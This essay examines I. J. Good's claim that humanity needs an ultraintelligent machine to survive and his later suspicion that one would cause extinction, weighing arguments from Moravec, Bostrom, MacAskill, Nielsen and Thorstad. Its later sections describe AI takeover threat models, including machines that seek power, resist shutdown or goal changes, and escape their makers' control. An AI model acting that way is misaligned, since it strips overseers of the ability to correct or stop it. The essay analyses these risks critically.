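# Whether humanity needs advanced AI to survive or would be destroyed by it

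## I. J. Good's claim, his reversal and the question they leave

Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, first claimed that humanity needs advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to survive, and later suspected that such AI would destroy it. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998, he wrote in a short autobiographical account that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The film-maker James Barrat brought that account to light in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

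Those two sentences contain the claims at issue. The *necessity claim* is that humanity will probably not survive in the long run unless it builds a machine of this kind. The *fatality claim* is that humanity will probably not survive building one. Good offered the second as a correction of the first, but both could be true, because the first is about what happens if nobody ever builds the machine and the second is about what happens if somebody does. In that case, the machine that might have removed humanity's other dangers would probably destroy humanity.

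### The argument of the 1965 paper

People remember the paper for a single paragraph of reasoning, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic statement of the idea. Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most writers now call this superintelligence. A machine that beats every living mathematician at mathematics but cannot run a company or plan a laboratory does not meet the definition.

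Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer of machines than any person, and Good concludes that it could design even better machines. He leaves a small step to the reader. If people designed the first such machine and it surpasses them at design, it can design something they could not have, which is presumably better than the machine they did design. Its successor is a better designer again, and so on. Good calls this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and says it would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

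Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better at design than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as good as the first machine. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that the gain is 10 per cent for the first successor and halves with each one after that, the machines improve forever but never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's premises hold in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who starts from the same paragraph, accordingly asks about growth rates, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains when it works on improving minds.

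Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, bases his objection on the history of engineering. Computers already make calculations and illustrations that no human could make, and designers in virtually every technical field depend on them. Vinding borrows an example from the writer Ramez Naam. The chip maker Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that help to design the next ones. This loop has produced continued growth but no abrupt explosion. The objection works well against the view that every loop of self-improvement must lead to an explosion. It works less well against Good, because Intel's loop depends on people at every stage, and they do not get faster along with the chips. Good's machine surpasses people at everything and could do without them, though it might still have to wait for factories and experiments. Researchers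 would have to measure how much of the loop present AI systems have taken over.

Good also needed a reason to expect machines far cleverer than people, not just equally clever ones. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In a reply that Barrat quotes, Good accepted this but guessed that, if anyone could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

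Neither the necessity claim nor the fatality claim depends on an intelligence explosion. A machine that reached superintelligence over fifty years of steady work might still save humanity or destroy it. An explosion would reduce the time available to notice and correct a mistake.

Good concluded from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out the condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* both omit it, putting a full stop where Good put a comma. The omission is odd in MIRI's case, since MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exists to study the danger that the condition addresses. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Good 1964*, prints the whole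 passage, including Good's next remark, that people outside science fiction seldom make this point and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

This *docility proviso* makes the promise conditional. Barrat reads it as an admission that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn it from the machine. But a machine that gives truthful and complete instructions for its own restraint is already doing what its makers want, on the matter where it would gain most from disobeying. So the proviso assumes much of what it is meant to secure. A weaker reading may avoid this problem. Perhaps the machine need only be docile early on, while it is still limited enough for people to check its advice, and the advice then serves for its stronger successors. Whether this works depends on how far people can check the advice of a better mind than their own, and on whether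 docility in one generation carries over to the next. Much of the later dispute over the fatality claim concerns those two points.

### How Good's view moved

Good had described the explosion before his 1965 paper. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. On the last page he supposes that a machine costing perhaps $100 million is good enough to be put to work designing a better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody needs to work. The result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This is an early statement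 of what researchers now call *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

At this date Good thought the outcome was open and depended on the machines' aims, so he held neither the necessity claim nor the fatality claim. He also worried that the transition would be fast. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, which would leave very little time between having no good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His reason for wanting a long transition has held up better than his guess, which has aged badly. By 2013 Barrat could list neural networks in use for speech recognition, credit approval and robot control, all far short of ultraintelligence.

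Good took a more optimistic tone three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his contribution to *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), a collection he edited. He wrote that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The machines would then make political and economic suggestions, and humanity would at last have "an effective *deus ex machina*", the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot.

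Good also discussed the dangers in his essay. He wrote that the machines "would need to" give good advice to make up for the problems their own existence creates: overpopulation once they have eliminated disease, and unemployment once they have designed efficient robots. Any version of the necessity claim has to meet this condition, because a machine helps humanity survive only if it removes more danger than it brings. Good also wanted there eventually to be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and merge into a single machine, a possible path to world government. He wrote "presumably" but did not explain why two machines with different masters would agree to merge.

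Good saw that the machines' motives were a problem, since a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His remedy was to let it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. This would keep the intelligence explosion going but leave the machine just as selfish. Good also considered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same reply using chess programs, arguing that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

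In the 1965 paper the machine became a condition of survival, but Good gave little argument for this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in Virginia Tech's copy, goes straight from its famous first sentence to what people would need to understand about the brain to build the machine. Good gave about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages to "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value" and twenty to a theory of how assemblies of brain cells work. He did say that the machines would create social problems and might also solve them, along with those that "microbes and men" had created. This is a reason to think the machines useful. To show that humanity could not survive without them, he would have had to show that the problems microbes and men created are deadly and that only ultraintelligence can solve them.

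Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity" for this kind of runaway process, complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had captured its essence but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. His criticism is mostly fair to the 1965 paragraph, though the proviso partly answers it. But it is unfair to Good himself, who had already raised the possibility of extermination in 1958.

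In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss the safeguards that ultraintelligent machines would require. By 1982 he was complaining that hardly anyone wrote about ethical machines because "the urgent drives out the important". *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes this remark with approval. Good's own contribution, *Ethical machines*, starts from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he thought a reasonable beginning but useless for quantitative dilemmas such as dividing scarce resources. An ultraintelligent machine might do better by maximising expected utility, which means weighing the good and bad in each possible outcome by its probability. Someone would then have to settle how to compare one person's welfare with another's, how heavily to count future generations and what moral value to give non-human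 organisms. Good thought the machine could work out ethical principles for itself by analysing how humans behave, so people would not have to solve all this beforehand.

The 1982 plan follows the same order as the docility proviso of 1965. In both, people build the machine first and then ask it for what would have made it safe to build, which was a method of control in 1965 and an ethics in 1982. Both plans need a machine that is already willing to look for the right answer and act on it.

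Good reversed his claim in 1998, when the Computer Society of the IEEE gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it playfully, in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death. In it Good recalls the 1965 sentence as "his words during the Cold War" and corrects it. He adds that international competition means "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and that "we are lemmings". He closes by repeating a remark from the 1965 paper, that man would probably construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image. The remark was originally about engineering, since Good expected the first machine to imitate the brain, but in the biography it reads more like a warning.

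### How much weight the two sentences can bear

Good's 1998 correction is very little evidence that advanced AI would destroy humanity. It is a suspicion stated in a few lines of an unpublished note, known through one journalist. Its wording also has to be read charitably. Replacing "survival" with "extinction" in his original sentence makes the machine a precondition of extinction, as if nothing else could cause it. Good must have meant that building the machine will probably kill us. The reason he gave, competition between nations, does not support that conclusion. It might explain why people will build the machine whatever the risk, though whether it really leaves them no choice is disputed. It does not explain why the machine should be deadly once built, and "taking over" need not mean killing everyone.

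Good's motive for writing the 1965 sentence is also less certain than people often suppose. Barrat writes that Good saw humanity threatened by the arms race, pollution and war, and looked to a thinking machine to save the world a second time, after the wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park. This is plausible, since Good himself tied the words to the Cold War, but the rest is partly Barrat's reconstruction. Barrat writes of a link "in my mind" and of what Good "might have been thinking". Some of the details fit poorly. Barrat lists President Kennedy's assassination, in November 1963, among the events leading up to the idea, but the paper's note on dates, which flyingpenguin reproduces, puts the first draft in April 1963. The explosion had already appeared in Good's 1958 lecture, and his 1962 essay cites a page of his from 1951 for the idea.

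The word "early" allows a better test of the 1965 sentence. In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. "Early" therefore meant a few decades at most, and humanity has survived past all of these dates without the machine. This is some evidence against the sentence as Good wrote it, but weaker evidence than it seems, because if the sentence had been right, nobody would be here to observe it. It is hardly any evidence against the necessity claim as stated above, which concerns the long run and sets no date.

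### Two claims, four combinations

Since the two claims are independent, there are four possibilities.

| Necessity claim | Fatality claim | What it means for survival | What it implies for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | The machine is the way out, as Good held in 1965 | Build it, and before the other dangers strike |
| False | True | The machine is the main danger, roughly Good's view in 1998 | Do not build it |
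| True | True | Either course probably ends in extinction | Compare the odds, and work to make building safer and the other dangers smaller |
| False | False | Humanity probably survives either way | Decide mostly on other benefits and costs, while checking which course is safer |

The table is a rough guide, because both claims contain the word "probably". Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives in the long run if it builds the machine, and *q* the chance if it never does. The necessity claim means that *q* is below one half, and the fatality claim means that *p* is. The decision depends on which of the two is larger. If *q* is 10 per cent and *p* is 40 per cent, both claims are true, and building still quadruples the chance of survival. If *q* is 95 per cent and *p* is 80 per cent, both claims are false, and building quadruples the chance of extinction. So whether the fatality claim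 is true doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to build.

People could also build advanced AI later. Waiting may raise *p* as they learn more about alignment, but each year of waiting exposes them to everything else that could go wrong. Good's "early" was partly a judgement about that trade-off.

### What survives, and what kind of risk

"The survival of man" means the survival of the species, not of anyone in particular. In the ordinary course of things, everyone now living will be dead within about 130 years and humanity will still be here. People who ask whether "we" need the machine may mean either the species or the people alive today. On a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, a machine that cured ageing would be worth a great deal even if the species were in no danger. An *impersonal view* also counts the people who might live later, which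 makes extinction far worse than the deaths of those alive when it happens.

Extinction is also narrower than *existential catastrophe*, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If machines took control for good and kept a few million people comfortable but powerless, the species would have survived, and the fatality claim would be false if "survive" means only that. Most people would still call this a catastrophe, and it is a fair description of what Good feared in 1998 when he wrote of machines taking over. Never building superintelligence might also count as an existential catastrophe if humanity stagnated forever as a result, even if nobody died.

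Writers on these questions also distinguish dangers by how they depend on time. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as one stays in a given condition, as the chance of a fire does for a family living in a house with faulty wiring. Humanity's possession of nuclear weapons is a state risk. A *step risk*, also called a transition risk, comes once, in passing from one condition to another. Someone who walks across a frozen pond is in danger only during the crossing, and waiting for a harder frost may reduce that danger. The launch of superintelligence is the step risk in this dispute, and delaying it may reduce the danger if people learn more about how to control the machine in the meantime.

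The *background hazard* is the yearly probability of extinction from everything other than superintelligence. A background hazard of one in a thousand would give humanity about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. These figures assume that the hazard stays constant, and a good part of the case for the necessity claim depends on whether it does.

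## Arguments that humanity cannot survive without advanced AI

Good claimed that humanity needs advanced AI to survive, but he didn't argue for it. Julius Lukasiewicz also gave no argument when he repeated the claim in 1974, writing that survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, reprints his remark along with an argument for the claim from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have since made other arguments.

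### Moravec's argument from growth

Moravec grants that intelligent machines threaten human existence and then asks why anyone should hurry to build them. His answer comes to this:

Premise 1: Sooner or later something will happen that could destroy humanity, such as an unstoppable virus, a major asteroid or the expansion of the sun.

Premise 2: The bigger, more diverse and more competent a culture is, the better it can detect and deal with such dangers.

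Premise 3: Larger dangers come less often than smaller ones, so a growing culture can stay ahead of them.

Premise 4: Only a culture with intelligent machines can grow fast enough.

Conclusion: Humanity has very little choice but to build them.

Moravec is right that a culture which grows rapidly enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever". That chance is the product of the chances of surviving each century, and it stays above zero only if growth is rapid enough for the extinction risks of all the centuries to add up to a finite total. If the risk is 1 per cent this century and halves every century after that, the total is 2 per cent and humanity has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, extinction is certain in the end. If the risk is 1 per cent this century, half of that in the next, a third of it in the one after and so on, the total grows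 without limit and extinction is again certain. Yet humanity would still have about an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries, so failing to meet Moravec's condition need not matter very much.

Moravec's list of disasters gives little reason for haste. The sun will not make the Earth uninhabitable for roughly a billion years. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that our species has survived volcanic eruptions, meteor impacts and other natural hazards for tens of thousands of years, and that these seem unlikely to exterminate it in the near future. He thinks the greatest risks now come from human activity. This is a problem for Moravec, because a more competent culture is better at deflecting asteroids but also better at making weapons. Growth therefore protects a culture from outside dangers but could either increase or reduce the dangers it creates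 for itself.

Moravec wants a *culture* to survive, and he called intelligent machines our "mind children". If they carried human culture past the death of the sun, long after the last human had died, he would get what he wanted, but the fatality claim would also be true. His argument therefore supports the necessity claim only for people who count such machines as part of humanity or expect humans to survive alongside them. The argument also depends mainly on the premise that only intelligent machines allow enough growth, and the list of disasters does not support that premise.

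### Bostrom's argument from order of arrival

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considers dangers much nearer in time than the death of the sun. His main example is advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule, which people might use in war or terrorism.

Premise 1: If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity has to face the risk from it in any case.

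Premise 2: Nanotechnology and other new technologies bring serious risks of their own.

Premise 3: A superintelligence that turns out well could reduce or remove those risks, whereas nanotechnology would not remove the risk from superintelligence.

Conclusion: The overall risk is smallest if superintelligence comes first.

Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, because a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance falls to 72 per cent.

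But if humanity never builds superintelligence at all, it faces only nanotechnology and has a 90 per cent chance. Bostrom does not consider this case because he expects that people will have to take the gamble "no matter what". His argument is therefore about timing. It may give people a reason to build the machine early if they are going to build it anyway, but it doesn't show that they would die out without it. (The 90 per cent does assume that nanotechnology is a danger humanity meets once. If it is a state risk, the chance of surviving without superintelligence keeps falling as time goes on.)

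The advice about timing depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous in either order. If researchers use the extra time to cut its risk from 20 to 10 per cent, putting nanotechnology first gives an 81 per cent chance of survival and is slightly safer. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* gives a reason to expect the risk to rise instead. Advanced nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power, which would make it easier to build an AI by brute force without understanding how it works. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues expect AI smarter than humans to help avert long-term nuclear risks, which extends Bostrom's argument to a danger that already exists. They also write that people will find it easier to learn how to reduce the risks of AI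 as advanced AI gets closer. If so, a delay that also halts AI research would teach people rather little.

In 2003 Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop this argument, advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", although care and speed conflict. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he still wanted it to arrive before certain other dangerous technologies, but he was much less eager for speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of the book, explains that he finds fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, largely because he judges the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

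### The vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. The fear is that one of them will be black, a technology that devastates whatever civilisation discovers it. To get from this hypothesis to the necessity claim, one needs an argument like the following:

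Premise 1: If technology keeps advancing, somebody will eventually make a discovery that devastates civilisation by default.

Premise 2: Civilisation can then escape only if surveillance and enforcement, within countries and between them, become far better than they are now.

Premise 3: Only superintelligence could make them good enough.

Conclusion: If technology keeps advancing, humanity needs superintelligence.

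Bostrom's paper supports the first two premises but not the one about superintelligence. He imagines a surveillance system in which everybody wears a device that records what they do, software sorts the recordings, and human officers look into anything suspicious. This system would need good pattern recognition and many officers, but not superintelligence. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at about 15 per cent of the world's population dying. That would leave billions of people alive, so the hypothesis could be true without anything causing extinction.

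In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks how likely people are to discover a "recipe for ruin", his counterpart to the black ball. He means a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one if science continues under its present institutions. He points out that it would once have sounded absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done", even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well.

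This shows that terrible discoveries can surprise experts, but not that one of them will be cheap and easy, since the atomic bomb was neither. Nielsen declines to argue the point in detail because he thinks he would have to convey an entire culture. He suspects that people's views depend on their training, and that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much remains undiscovered in the physical world. He may be right, but this gives outsiders little basis for judging his claim.

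Nielsen also notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on what else exists at the time. A pathogen that would devastate one population might not harm another that is already immune. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine beforehand would protect people in such cases. But he thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people have. The only protection against those is probably to suppress the branches of science that lead to them, and a superintelligence could help only by policing research. Nielsen believes a superintelligence would also greatly speed up the discovery of such recipes. If so, building one for protection would expose humanity to them much sooner.

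### Stuck at a dangerous level

If new discoveries are so dangerous, humanity might try stopping where it is. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this would be dangerous too. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall by staying put and will be safe only at the top. His argument, with the role of AI made explicit, is this:

Premise 1: Humanity has, or soon will have, technologies that put it at risk every year, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

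Premise 2: Only further technology can bring that risk down far enough.

Premise 3: As birth rates fall, the world will run short of researchers and progress will stall, unless AI takes over their work.

Conclusion: Without advanced AI, humanity stays at a dangerous level of technology and the yearly risk adds up until it is fatal.

The danger of a stall depends almost entirely on the size of the yearly risk. If it is one in a thousand, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a stall of five hundred years. If it is one in ten thousand, the chance is about 95 per cent. The premise that only further technology can reduce the risk is also doubtful for nuclear weapons, since governments can dismantle them. But governments would still know how to rebuild them, and would have to keep a promise not to do so for as long as the stall lasted.

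The vulnerable world hypothesis and the argument from stagnation are compatible, even though the first treats discovery as the danger and the second treats the lack of it as the danger. Together they make a stronger case than either does alone. If continued discovery will eventually produce something fatal, and stopping leaves humanity exposed to the dangers it already faces, then humanity needs a large and lasting improvement in its ability to protect itself. This is probably the best case for the claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive, but it leaves open how soon humanity needs the improvement and whether it has to be superintelligence.

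### Needed eventually, or needed early

These arguments do not easily support Good's claim that the machine must be built early. The natural disasters Moravec describes would allow a wait of many centuries. Bostrom's argument from order of arrival favours building superintelligence before the rival technology, however long that takes. If nanotechnology is two hundred years away, superintelligence could take a hundred and ninety and still come first. Governments might also secure that order by slowing the rival technology down.

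The vulnerable world hypothesis implies a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. Nielsen is more worried about recipes for ruin than most people, but he sees superintelligence as a large part of what makes the problem urgent. He writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably set aside his worry about technology in general and leave it to future generations, because humans have so far done surprisingly well at handling the problems that technology creates. Someone who agrees with him about the danger therefore has no obvious reason to hurry to build superintelligence.

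The argument from stagnation comes closest to supporting Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, since every year spent at a dangerous level of technology carries some risk of catastrophe. But another year of preparation may also reduce the risk of building the machine. If the background risk is small, that reduction will often be larger than the risk added by waiting.

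### Protection without superintelligence

To show that humanity needs superintelligence to survive, someone would have to show that no alternative or combination of alternatives is enough. Nobody has shown this, though some of the alternatives are weaker than they look.

Narrow AI, meaning systems that are very capable within a limited field, is the nearest substitute. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible. Such a system might design vaccines without being able to run a country or plan its own escape. He also points out in *The Future of Humanity* that the biotechnology that could produce new viruses will also produce better diagnostics, vaccines and antiviral drugs. But people have to know which problem to give a narrow system, so it is less useful against dangers nobody has thought of, which are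 the ones that make the vulnerable world hypothesis frightening.

Coordination would help with dangers that come from rivalry. Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, which could be a world government or a single superintelligence. A singleton could end wars, arms races and the habit of leaving global problems for others to deal with. But it might also adopt a policy that stopped growth, and nothing would correct the mistake, because it would have no outside competitors and perhaps could not be overthrown. This objection applies to a superintelligence at least as much as to a government.

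The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives reasons to expect rather little from coordination. He examines the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. One proposed cause of the fall is that humanity becomes more united. Thorstad replies that a nation with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's reason to prevent extinction, so uniting it with all the others would make prevention at most twenty times as important to those in charge. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far bigger change. But his argument covers only the motives of those in charge, and unity would also change the dangers they face. A united world would have no foreign enemy to fight a nuclear war against, however little its rulers cared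 about future generations. Thorstad's argument works better for terrorism, where the threat comes from small groups that would still exist after unification.

Humanity could also build refuges, such as stocked, isolated settlements on Earth or colonies elsewhere. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. Thorstad doubts that colonies would do much against deliberate attack, since scientists able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could presumably get it to Mars, and a machine that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to let a few Martian colonists stop it. This seems right about attackers who want to kill everybody, but too pessimistic about accidents and wars, in which nobody is trying to reach the last survivors. A colony months away by spacecraft would have time to isolate itself from an ordinary pandemic. Because the necessity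 claim concerns extinction, keeping a few thousand people alive would be enough if they could rebuild.

The remaining alternative is to produce more intelligent people. Good's own fallback in 1962 was specially bred geniuses, and sixty years later MacAskill mentioned cloning or genetically engineering gifted researchers as a way to keep progress going. Breeding would be slow because it takes several human generations. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. An emulation of someone with known motives might be safer than an AI built from scratch. But emulations could copy themselves and compete, so Yudkowsky and colleagues want research on preventing dangerous evolution among them. Nielsen adds that technologies for enhancing human intelligence might help against a rogue machine but also create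 new opportunities for misuse.

Whether human enhancement could replace superintelligence depends on how superintelligence is defined. Bostrom defines it as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he explicitly includes intellects made of living brain tissue. Sufficiently enhanced humans would therefore be superintelligent, and if they saved humanity, the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to survive would be true. The same outcome would make the claim false under Good's definition, which requires a machine. People who find the claim obvious may have in mind a weaker one, that humanity needs to get much better at solving problems, which is much easier to believe.

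### Whether success would last

Even if nothing else could protect humanity, superintelligence would have to protect it for good, or at least for a very long time. Thorstad's model shows how strongly humanity's expected survival depends on keeping the risk of extinction low. If that risk is *r* in every century, humanity would survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. Thorstad uses the formula to measure the value of the future, with each century worth a fixed amount.

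If the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent per century, humanity can expect to last about 6,400 centuries. If it drops only to 1 per cent, humanity can expect to last about 65. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, humanity can expect only about four centuries even with a later risk of 0.01 per cent, because it will almost certainly die out before the risk drops. Thorstad concludes that people who believe the risk is high now must also assume a short dangerous period and an extremely low later risk if preventing extinction is to be as valuable as they think. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad again argues that a high estimate of the risk greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction.

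He also thinks the usual explanation for why the risk is high now, that technology has become so destructive, is a reason to doubt that it will fall later. Future technology will be more powerful still, so one might expect the risk to keep rising. He finds the arguments that wisdom, wealth or settling space will reverse this inconclusive. He takes no position on AI. In a footnote he mentions the argument that a superintelligence might end the time of perils, but he sets it aside because it raises too many questions for a single paper. His critique makes superintelligence look more necessary by casting doubt on the other ways to reduce the risk, but it also shows how much superintelligence would have to do. It would have to cut the risk from 20 per cent per century to 0.01 per cent, a factor of two thousand, and then keep it there.

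Supporters of the AI route can answer that a superintelligence would have abilities that nothing on Thorstad's list has. It could watch for dangerous research everywhere at once and enforce the same treaty for thousands of years. Bostrom's 2003 paper gives a reason to expect such constancy. An agent whose top goal is to protect humanity will not choose to change that goal, because it will see that the change would leave humanity less protected. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But Bostrom limits his argument to a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and says that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that people will build the machine that way. It also covers only deliberate changes,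 so a goal could still drift through error.

Another answer is that risk should not be measured by the century. If most of the present danger is a step risk, such as the launch of superintelligence, it goes away once humanity has taken the step, whenever that is, and nothing further has to reduce it. This is a fair reply about the danger from AI itself. But the claim that humanity needs advanced AI to survive depends on the other dangers, and some of those, such as nuclear weapons, are state risks that would remain after the launch unless the superintelligence removed them.

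Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the danger from superintelligence comes from the power it would give itself or its user. Even a perfectly obedient machine could do terrible harm if controlled by a dictator or a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which looked for weapons to kill nearly everyone. He adds that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, solving alignment is not enough to reduce the risk. Many obedient machines with different masters could leave humanity in more danger than before. A single machine, or a group of people controlling it, might keep everyone safe, but humanity's future would then depend on the goals of that machine or group.

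Another reply to Thorstad is that his model uses a fixed risk per century, but nobody knows what the risk is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent per century. The average is about 5 per cent, and a constant risk of that size would leave humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. With the risk uncertain, the chance is about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 0.1 per cent. This is a good reason not to despair of a long future after superintelligence, but it applies equally to a world that never builds it. On these figures, the necessity claim is still narrowly true over ten thousand years, since the chance of survival is less than half, but anyone who thinks the lower risk slightly more likely should reject it over that period.

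## Arguments that building it would be fatal

A superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers only if humanity first survived building it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that it would not. Nate Soares is the president of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their book is the main modern statement of the fatality claim. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly. The argument comes to five steps:

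1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so such a machine will seek power and resist anyone who tries to switch it off.
3. Training does not reliably give a machine the goal its makers intend.
4. Nobody can correct the failure at the moment when it matters, because by then the machine is too capable to stop.
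5. An unstoppable machine with the wrong goal will leave no humans alive.

If all five hold, anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will probably kill everybody, themselves included.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. MIRI's example of a capable system with a fixed goal is Stockfish, the leading chess program. It plans ingeniously and changes tactics as soon as an opponent blocks them, but it never goes easy on the opponent out of fairness or mercy.

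Unlike the chess engine Stockfish, a superintelligence could ask whether its goal matters. Some philosophers therefore expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and act on it. The usual answer is that a mind can understand what people value without caring about it, just as a confidence trickster often understands trust better than his victims do. Even if moral knowledge did move some minds, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, requires only that others could remain unmoved. This is probably the safest step in the argument, but it leaves open how likely people are to build a machine with a terrible goal.

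### Why a machine would seek power

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A machine looking for a cure for cancer and a machine trading shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither can achieve anything once it has been switched off. Each therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct. According to MIRI, if a machine persistently steers the world towards some outcome, a person who interferes is an obstacle like any other. So is anyone who tries to give it a new goal, because it would then stop working towards its current one, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he would then kill them.

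Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this reasoning conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The fatality claim needs the third, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

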